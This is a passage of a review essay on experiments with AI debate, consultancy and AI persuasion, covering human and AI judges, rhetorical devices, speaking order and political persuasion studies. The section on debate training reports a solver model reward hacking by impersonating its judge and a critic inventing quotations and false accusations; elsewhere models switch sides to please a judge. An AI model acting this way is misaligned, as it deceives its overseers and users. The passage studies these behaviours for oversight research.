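The debates have no such figure because GPT-4o argued for both answers under the same rules, so nobody was pushing judges in one direction. The 23 points measure how much influence someone gains by controlling a person's only adviser, but not how much of that influence would remain if the person also heard an opponent.

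### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people had weaker views, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each of ten subjects, they wrote a true general claim and a false one, plus ten pairs of more specific claims that followed from them. For example, someone who thinks humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only researched supersonic travel in the 1970s. In fact, the country banned supersonic passenger flights that decade. The researchers tried to recruit equal numbers of people who believed each general claim.

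Each person took part in only one session, so nothing they learned could carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters or the single consultant, with three turns of up to 100 words. The 92 people in the debate group went from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the 80 who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

After the debates, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4 switched from right to wrong. After the consultancies, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Consultancies therefore changed more minds but did not improve accuracy. They also raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debates.

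Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy and consultancy didn't. For human judges, this doesn't show that debate was better than consultancy, because they compare each group with its own starting point and do not report a direct test between the two. A rough calculation from their figures gives mixed results. The debate group finished 9 points ahead, which is well within the range of chance for groups of this size. Its improvement was 19 points larger than the consultancy group's, with a margin of error of about 17, so that difference is just statistically significant. But the debate group began below 50% and had more room to improve.

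Most of debate's gain came from people who started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy among those with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate changes what people believe about related questions. After reading about the 1970s ban, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because these participants did about as well as those asked about the debated claim itself. But the rise wasn't significant, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups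 runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data fit full transfer and almost no transfer about equally well.

This matters for reflection because people thinking through a big question rarely hear a debate on every part of it. If Nora heard two assistants argue about how doctors check consent, it would be useful to know whether that made her a better judge of what they told her about palliative care.

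### Votes and discussions

To test juries of people, Carro and colleagues afterwards grouped participants who had seen the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their answers as votes. The panel members never met. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

The panels had the largest gains in the study but didn't end up far ahead of individuals. Of the people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. The panels gained more mainly because they started lower. Before the debate, fewer than half of individuals were right on average, and in that case a majority vote is even less likely to be right, as jury theory predicts.

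Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy after debates. Carro and colleagues found that 74% of answers from people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right. This is probably why the weighted vote did a little better. After a consultancy, confidence went up with no gain in accuracy, so weighting votes by confidence would be riskier there.

Discussing a debate with other people didn't make readers more accurate. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked about it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their confidence kept rising during the discussion, from 66 to 71. This suggests writing down an answer after hearing opposing advocates, before talking it over with friends.

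### AI models as judges

Developers would like AI models to do the judging, since people are slow and expensive. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate was much less reliable with AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after a debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% with a consultant. The researchers did compare the two directly here and found no difference. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while three other commercial models showed no significant change.

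When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a true or a false belief, as in the AI juries, debate tended to push it further towards that belief. Consultancy instead made it less certain of the belief in both cases. Judges told to hold the true belief fell from 92% to 75%, and those told to hold the false belief rose from 11% to 21%.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps more when it gives the judge missing information than when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain why models did well in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the story was hidden, and badly here, where they had probably learned the facts in training. But people in this experiment also had to revise beliefs, and debate helped them.

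Smaller models' verdicts depended on which side's arguments they read first, which should make no difference. The two sides of each debate spoke at the same time, and the researchers showed the judge their arguments in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Choosing which side to print first would have a steering effect of about 20 points on either model, nearly as much as GPT-4o had on Rahman's judges when it was their only adviser. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

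Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and these simulated people were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the real ones. Debate beat consultancy for every type of AI judge they tried. The two studies used different models and questions, and slightly different ways of inducing beliefs, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

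### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Elasky and colleagues share the objection that consultancy is an artificially weak rival, and the data from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose that an adviser argues for the truth in a share q of conversations, and that people respond to it as Rahman's judges did. Their accuracy would be

$$q \times 83.9\% + (1-q) \times 37.4\%$$

If a single adviser argues for the truth half the time (q = 0.5), people's accuracy is about 61%. At a q of about 0.7, it matches the 70.1% they reach with debate, and at 0.9 it would be 79%.

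Ordinary assistants probably score above the 70% mark on questions like these. When Carro and colleagues asked five commercial models which of two claims was true, the models were right between 85% and 93% of the time. People who read a debate between two copies of a more capable model were right 57.6% of the time. On these questions, people would have been right more often if they had asked a single model and believed its answer.

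That advice works only if nobody has tampered with the assistant. Suppose its maker cares about one question in ten and has it argue for the false answer on those. Users would still be right 79% of the time overall, so any test of average accuracy would favour the single assistant over a debate. But on the questions the maker cares about, they would be right only 37% of the time. They might do even worse, because people come to trust an assistant that is usually right. A debate would make people somewhat less accurate when the single assistant is honest, but more accurate when it isn't, as long as the true side still has a capable debater.

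The objection is strong against claims that debate gives people better answers than an ordinary assistant does, but weaker against using consultancy to study steering. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to let the consultant choose its own answer, which researchers call open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues tested it, along with a debate in which one side argues for the answer the model would have picked anyway. In debates run by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree. Their open consultancy has no critic. A weaker model, which can see the full problem and solution, then judges whether the solution is correct.

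They scored judges by how well they recognised correct solutions and how well they recognised incorrect ones, and averaged the two, so that a judge who approved everything would score badly. Debate helped with three of the five pairs of models:

| Model arguing | Model judging | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
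| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first result depends on how the judge's instructions are worded, and fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified them. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

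Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the other two. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached after a consultancy. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the model began summarising what the two speakers said as if it were testimony. The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that the result may not carry over to questions whose answers a program can't check.

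People can make the same mistake. Someone who hears two assistants disagree may feel she has been thorough and stop checking either of them. Rahman's and Carro's studies recorded how people's answers and confidence changed, but not whether people checked the arguments, so the studies don't show how common this is.

Almost all of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. In the programming tests, the researchers also replaced the critic with a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended its own solution. Debate still worked better, so having one adviser examine the other's work was more useful than hearing each promote its own. If that holds for people, Nora would get more from pasting her first assistant's answer into the second and asking what is wrong with it than from asking both her original question.

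We still lack an experiment with human judges that compares debate with an assistant trying to be helpful and with one told to lay out both sides fairly. The closest evidence on an even-handed adviser comes from Parrish's first study, in which judges did best when they saw the evidence from both sides without any arguments. But partisans had selected that evidence, and judges could find the rest of the story on the same screen. A useful experiment would also have someone try to push each kind of adviser in both directions, to measure steering as well as accuracy.

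The AI debates also had one model argue both sides. GPT-4o debated itself in Rahman's study, Claude Opus 4.5 did in Carro's, and each proposer in Elasky's faced a critic built on the same model. If that model doesn't know about an important study, neither side will mention it. The closest match to Nora's two assistants was a condition in Carro's study in which 105 participants read a debate and then discussed it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which were made by different companies and assigned to opposite sides. After the discussion, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

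## Experiments on unequal advantages between the two sides

In most of the AI debates described so far, one model argued both sides under the same rules, so the only obvious advantage either side had was being right. Advocates outside the laboratory are rarely so evenly matched. One may speak first, write more, sound more expert or run on a better model, and any of these can win people over without giving them a reason to agree. Defenders of debate argue that the opponent can offset such advantages by replying. Researchers have tested this claim with several kinds of advantage, with mixed results.

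### Rhetorical devices in detective stories

Liu and colleagues, who supplied the formula for the steering effect, built 68 debates from four short mysteries. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each side recounted the facts, made its case and then rebutted the other, and neither could invent evidence. For each story, they wrote one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used a rhetorical device. The sixteen covered four devices, with two versions of each device for each side.

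A debater using anchoring kept organising its argument around the facts in its own opening account. A verbose debater wrote a longer argument with one extra supporting reason. The third device was technical or legal-sounding jargon, and the fourth was a logical fallacy, such as insisting that a witness is either exactly right or has made up the whole encounter.

The researchers then had 369 people read one debate each, without the story, and choose a suspect for a small bonus if they were right. When the first speaker used a device, 66.9% of readers chose the first speaker's suspect. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% did. The steering effect is therefore

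$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(66.9\% - 49.7\%) = 8.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Put another way, about 59 of every 100 readers sided with whichever debater used the device, when an even split would have been 50. No single device had a statistically significant effect, because only 72 to 76 people saw each one:

| Device | Steering effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
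| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The four estimates are so uncertain that the devices could easily be equally effective. Among the 72 people who read a plain debate, 70.8% chose the first speaker's suspect, slightly more than when the first speaker had a device. The devices may have helped mainly the second speaker, by reducing an advantage the first speaker already had, but 72 people are too few to be sure.

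Before showing the altered debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices that had already worked on at least one AI model, and ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. However, someone who wanted to steer people would screen messages in the same way, and could screen many more.

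When the researchers gave one side a rhetorical device, they also rewrote only that side's turns and left the opponent's unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering the plain version of the argument, and couldn't object that the jargon was empty or that a witness might be honestly mistaken. So the experiment is good evidence that the presence of an opponent doesn't cancel a rhetorical advantage, but weak evidence about what happens when the opponent notices the device and points it out.

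We also can't credit the opponent with the difference between 8.6 points and the roughly 23 points by which GPT-4o moved people when it was their only adviser, because the two experiments used different questions and different methods of influencing people.

Of the people who read an altered debate, 30% correctly said afterwards which side was using biased argument. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but their verdicts were about as accurate as the others' (52% against 51%). That side was right half the time, so discounting it was a mistake about half the time. The researchers asked about bias only after people had given a verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who read a plain debate reported noticing bias nearly as often (49%) as people who read an altered one (55%).

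Even the most confident people were right less than half the time. More confident people were also more likely to have sided with the device, though this trend was barely significant. Weighting votes by confidence helped the panels in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, but it could strengthen the effect of any manipulation in the debate.

### Speaking first

In Liu and colleagues' study, readers were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. If the order alone caused the overall difference, whoever chose the order would have a steering effect of about 11 points, more than the rhetorical devices had.

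However, the researchers never reversed the order within a story. The true accuser spoke first in the mysteries about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. The 63% and 41% figures therefore come from different pairs of mysteries, and the second pair may have been harder. Among readers who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 29% and 51% in the second.

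There is a little evidence that order did matter. The six AI models that screened the debates also judged the four plain ones, and they sided with the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. By their verdicts, the first speakers didn't have the better case. But AI judges can have order preferences of their own, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four AI models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions in front of an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In sequential debates, where the second debater sees the first one's argument before answering and has the last word, the judge favoured the second debater far more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The smaller AI judges in the 2026 study instead leaned towards whichever side they read first. People who hear political messages weeks apart tend to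 favour the latest.

Designers can't tell in advance which speaker the speaking order will disadvantage, so they can't compensate with a fixed bonus.

### Arguing against one's own leaning

The 2025 study was mainly about a less visible advantage, believing the side one is assigned to argue. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie may depend on whether a debater has that belief, so Carro and colleagues measured each model's opinions before the debates.

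The researchers started with 300 questions that have no established correct answer, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, then reworded it and asked again, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed consistent under rewording. They treated a consistent answer as a belief, which they admit is a rough method. In the simultaneous debates, where both sides write each turn without seeing the other's, every model argued for both answers against every other model. The researchers also showed the judge each debate in both orders.

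All four models had higher Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, when they argued for the answer they had given on their own. This was also true in consultancies, where they had no opponent. The models differed in skill too. o3 won more than 70% of its debates, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash won fewer than half of theirs.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder, but the judge's own opinions may instead explain the result. On average, their judge picked the same answer to a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing and in what order, and the researchers suspect that its opinions played a large part. AI models probably agree with one another on many moral dilemmas, so a debater arguing for its own view would often be arguing for the judge's view too, and would win for that reason.

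A further test fits the second explanation better. The researchers had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. If conviction made models argue better, we would expect the reverse. Neither judge was human, so we don't know whether people would respond to a model's leaning.

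Under either explanation, a debate between two copies of one model may be less even than it looks. Suppose a company runs a debate for Nora, and its model leans towards legalising assisted dying. The two copies have the same knowledge and skill, but the copy opposing legalisation has to argue against its leaning. This may not matter if the judge is a person whose opinions differ from the model's. But if people also respond to something like conviction, the company's training choices will give one side an advantage in every debate it hosts, even if nobody changes the rules.

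Letting debaters choose their own side avoids that problem but creates another. Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge whose character conflicted with the models' own views, then asked each model which side it would like to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would probably prefer, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Nora has told her first assistant a great deal about herself. If her second assistant knew as much, both might drift towards her existing opinion, leaving neither to argue against it.

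### Volume and speed

An advocate that can write faster and at greater length than its rival has an advantage that people may not notice. The best evidence on the size of this advantage comes from comparisons of AI and human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 one-to-one text conversations. In three of them, either an AI system or a human tried to change how much someone agreed with a British policy proposal, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant heard only one persuader at a time, so these experiments measure how much a persuader can change someone's view, but not whether an opponent would cancel the effect.

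The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems beat every group, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

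In a second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap. They coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also made the AI write replies about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long as they did before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Compared with unrestricted AI |
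|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and pace | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

When limited to human length and pace, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its conversations lasted as many turns as before, so it hadn't simply lost people's attention. But it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

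The number of *accurate* claims did worse, at 75%. Participants were also poor at recognising false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one that moves a particular person, or people might treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, and the pattern across groups is only a correlation.

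The pattern is still worrying for debate because a debater who fits ten quick claims into 100 words leaves the opponent 100 words to answer all ten, and showing that a claim is false usually takes longer than making it. Under Irving and his co-authors' rule that a single misleading point loses the debate, the opponent needs to refute only the weakest of the ten, but human judges may not apply the rule.

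The unrestricted AI moved people about 14 points on the agreement scale, and an elite debater moved them about 8. If opposing effects simply subtracted, someone who heard both would move 6 points towards the AI's side, so even the weaker advocate would remove more than half of the AI's effect. None of these experiments tested whether the effects subtract this way. The stronger advocate might do better than this estimate because it can answer the weaker one's arguments, or worse because the weaker one can expose its false claims.

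Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways strong AI persuaders could concentrate influence. Campaigns and companies that can afford the best systems could beat opponents who have the better case. And if both sides have the best systems, the companies that make them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Mill's requirement of "equal talent and energy" might then not be met, even though both sides use the same systems.

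When the researchers asked people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This fading doesn't help someone who votes the following week, and the study didn't cover people who return to the same assistant every few evenings, as Nora did.

### What training teaches debaters

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use, so their results don't show whether AI systems would learn such tricks on their own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a case in which a model did. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, approved its answers as judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

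When the solver was trained alone, it learned to win the judge's approval instead of solving the problems, a behavior called reward hacking. It began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such commentary. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

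The researchers then trained the same model in two roles, as a solver and as a critic rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained alone, and then stayed near its peak instead of falling. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Having an opponent removed one persuasive advantage, since the solver no longer gained by impersonating the judge.

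However, the critic also gained an advantage in early runs, when its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers had to limit its critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They write that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated.

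Telling the critic to be fair made no lasting difference. The researchers told one version to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, and another to present the strongest case against the solver. Both ended up pointing out skipped steps but also quibbling over the wording of problems. Training rewarded them for winning, and this overrode the instructions. This is a reason to doubt that a company could keep an advocate honest just by telling it to be.

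The experiment also contains the most direct test of a right of reply. With the ordinary judge, letting the solver answer the critic did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solver's work and falsely accusing it of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level the ordinary judge reached without a reply. The solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but its reply seems to have returned the judge's attention to the mathematics.

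A right of reply may therefore matter most to people who can't check the arguments themselves, such as Nora when her assistants disagree about forty foreign studies. But the evidence comes from one AI judge and questions with definite answers, and the researchers expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to catch on subjective questions.

They also found that telling the truth is harder to learn than attacking. In a side experiment, they rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly at persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent to learn from. An advocate trained to win by finding fault could become very good at raising doubts about true claims but learn to defend them more slowly.

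### Swapping, limiting, matching and checking

Designers can remove some of these advantages by rule. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used matched models, simultaneous turns and equal word limits, and ran every debate in both orders.

Showing the debate in both orders, or choosing the order at random, stops anyone from steering readers by deciding who goes first, but it doesn't make any particular reader less sensitive to order. If the first speaker has an advantage, half the readers will see the true side first and half will see it second, so the advantage will cause errors in both directions. An AI judge can read the debate twice, once in each order with no memory of the other reading, and average its verdicts, but a person would remember the first reading.

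Reversing the order also requires debaters to write simultaneously, because in a sequential debate each turn answers the one before, and the exchange would make no sense backwards. The drawback is that debaters can respond only to the previous round.

A limit on length has the best experimental support. It stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in training, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited both the length and the speed of the AI's messages, its lead over human experts disappeared. But the DeepMind researchers found that short critiques left too little room to explain subtle errors, even where an explanation could plausibly have helped the judge. Equal length also doesn't ensure an equal number of claims or prevent jargon and fallacies. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a limit on claims might work better than a limit on words, but none of these researchers tried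 one.

Using the same model on both sides makes the debaters equally skilled, but it doesn't make the two positions equally easy to defend or remove the model's own leaning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) accounts for unequal positions when comparing two debaters by having each argue both answers and averaging the results. The average is a fair measure of the debaters' skill because an easy position helps both of them equally.

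Nora could try the swap with her two rival products. She could ask the assistant that leans towards yes for its best case for no, and the other for its best case for yes. If she agrees with the same assistant both times, its skill is influencing her more than the position is. This would take her an evening, but the assistants might not argue very hard against their own leanings.

Liu and colleagues suggest a remedy that applies to judges rather than debaters, a checklist like those legal scholars have proposed for courts. Before giving a verdict, judges would consider how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and how each side answered the other. The idea comes partly from what the study's readers wrote. Readers who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else.

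Most of that gap comes from the necklace mystery, where the decisive clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet. Readers who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the rest were right in 4 of 16, many of them distracted by the large pockets of a colonel's baggy suit. In the quarterback mystery, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone mentioned it. Good clues were more available in some stories than in others.

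Attention to physical evidence did not protect people from the devices. Readers who relied on it sided with the debater using the device in 31 of 45 cases (69%), no better than other readers. A checklist might therefore make people more accurate without making them harder to steer, though nobody has yet tested one with AI debates. Whoever writes the checklist also gains some influence by choosing which considerations a judge looks at. If Nora's checklist asked only whether each assistant had cited a source for its claims about safeguards, it would leave out her father's last weeks.

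## Experiments on politics and values, where there is no known answer

Liu and colleagues could count correct verdicts because each of their detective stories had a culprit. A vote on assisted dying has no known correct answer, so if more people vote yes after hearing two AI advocates, we can't use accuracy to determine whether they learned something or one advocate pushed them.

Researchers can still measure the steering effect, which is how far people move when an advocate pushes them in each direction. They can ask the same people again a month later to see how much of the change remains. They can explain how the advocates worked and ask whether people still stand by their views, as in the book-buying experiment. They can also ask each person to write the best case for the side she rejected, and have people on that side judge whether she has stated their reasons fairly. This last measure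 is close to Mill's own test, and it is the nearest substitute for a known answer on a question of value.

Each of these measures can mislead if used alone. A view that lasts a month may be well considered, or it may be the result of a good sales pitch. Someone who can state both sides well can still be steered from one to the other. Most political experiments measure how far opinions move, and only some check whether the change lasts.

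These experiments also usually record agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of a choice between A and B. The steering effect is then half the difference between the average positions of people pushed towards A and people pushed towards B. A move of 10 points on this scale may not change anyone's vote, so these figures aren't comparable with the 23 points by which GPT-4o shifted people's answers about COVID-19.

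### How far one AI advocate moves people

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. One of 19 language models tried to persuade each person of an assigned position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

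A month after a single short conversation with GPT-4o and no follow-up, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in their views.

Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, the most of any instruction, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. The researchers also had models write at least 12 drafts of each reply and send the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive, which is almost exactly the attack in Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

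That result helps anyone who wants to provide an opponent, because a cheap advocate can apparently compete with an expensive one. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A second advocate would therefore have more errors to expose, if it could find them quickly enough.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. Each chatbot argued for one candidate, with instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) summarises the American results and a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) gives figures for three national elections.

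| Vote | People in the study | Movement on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024: likely Trump voters with a pro-Harris chatbot | 2,306 in both US groups | 3.9 points towards Harris |
| United States, 2024: likely Harris voters with a pro-Trump chatbot | | 1.5 or 2.3 points towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025: voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025: voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate | 2,118 | about 10 points |
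| Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelic drugs | not given | 10 points or more |

AIhub puts the pro-Trump chatbot's effect at 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gave 2.3 in an interview with Science in Poland. Even the small American effects were larger than those of traditional campaign advertising, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The Massachusetts vote is the closest to Nora's because it was on a policy. The effect may have been larger there because fewer people had settled loyalties.

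The partisan chatbot influenced these voters even though, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they knew it would try to persuade them.

In all three countries, the chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than their rivals, although all had instructions to be factual. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Opposing advocates would not automatically correct this imbalance. Suppose a Polish voter hears one chatbot argue for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski and another for the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. The first can point out more errors in the second's claims. She may conclude that Nawrocki has the weaker case, when the model may only have argued it badly.

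There is also evidence that chatbots are less unusually persuasive than these figures suggest. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a 2025 study, compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and found them almost equally persuasive across three issues. If so, the main reason to worry about a biased assistant may be that people regularly ask it for advice, which they don't do with campaign advertisements.

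### An AI that disagrees

Several researchers have varied how a single chatbot responds to a person's opinion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot always disagreed with the person, another always agreed, and a third offered one argument for the person's view and one against it. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an old model.

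Sixteen of 27 people (59%) had changed their stance after five to ten rounds with the opposing chatbot, compared with 9 of 29 (31%) with the balanced one and 9 of 27 (33%) with the one that agreed. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots is statistically significant. Song and colleagues also call the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots significant in a summary table, but not in their text. The text is correct, because the usual test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.056.

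A third of people changed their stance after hearing nothing but agreement, so some of the movement was ordinary wavering. The researchers also counted a move to "not sure" as a change. Still, this is a rare comparison of partisan and even-handed assistants on a question without a right answer. The opposing chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of the claim in opposite directions, and the balanced chatbot changed about half as many minds as the opposing one. The experiment can't show whether people who spoke to the balanced chatbot weighed both arguments and kept their view, or thought less hard because nobody challenged them.

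People trusted the opposing chatbot less, though they often thought its reasoning was stronger. This could be a problem for model pluralism, because users who can choose their assistants may drop the one that makes them reconsider.

People can also argue against an AI themselves. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans for two sessions, 14 days apart, on subjects such as voting by mail. Some defended their own view while an AI argued the other side. Others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays without an AI.

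People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the other side than people who argued against themselves. The gap between their opinions of the two political camps also shrank more. Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues treat movement towards the other side as depolarisation, which is sensible for their purpose. But an AI that could talk anyone into whatever it was arguing would also score very well on this measure, so the same movement could be a bad sign for someone worried about steering.

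The people who argued against themselves came closest to practising what Mill recommends. At first, they reported understanding the other side less well than people who wrote the same kind of essay alone. Two weeks later, their general tendency to see things from other people's point of view had risen slightly, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that found this, and the essay group used for comparison had only ten people. Across all conditions, talking to an AI was no better than writing an essay. People who defended their own view against an AI ended up less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay.

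### Values that clash with the advocate's

People with strong political loyalties may respond to an opposing argument by holding their views more firmly. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested this with 336 Americans, using the defence budget as the topic. One chatbot argued for cutting the budget, one argued for raising it, and one stayed neutral, but all three gave the same facts. The researchers told both partisan chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, so both used the same value to push people towards opposite conclusions.

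People rated their preference on defence spending from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (raise substantially), before and after. On average they moved down 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for cuts and up 0.18 with the one that argued for increases. That is a steering effect of 0.31 of a point, equivalent to about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The neutral chatbot also moved people down, by 0.25. Compared with it, only the chatbot that argued for increases had a clear effect. But the neutral chatbot may have leaned towards cuts, or people may have become less keen on defence spending just by thinking about it. Neither possibility changes the steering effect, which is calculated without the neutral chatbot.

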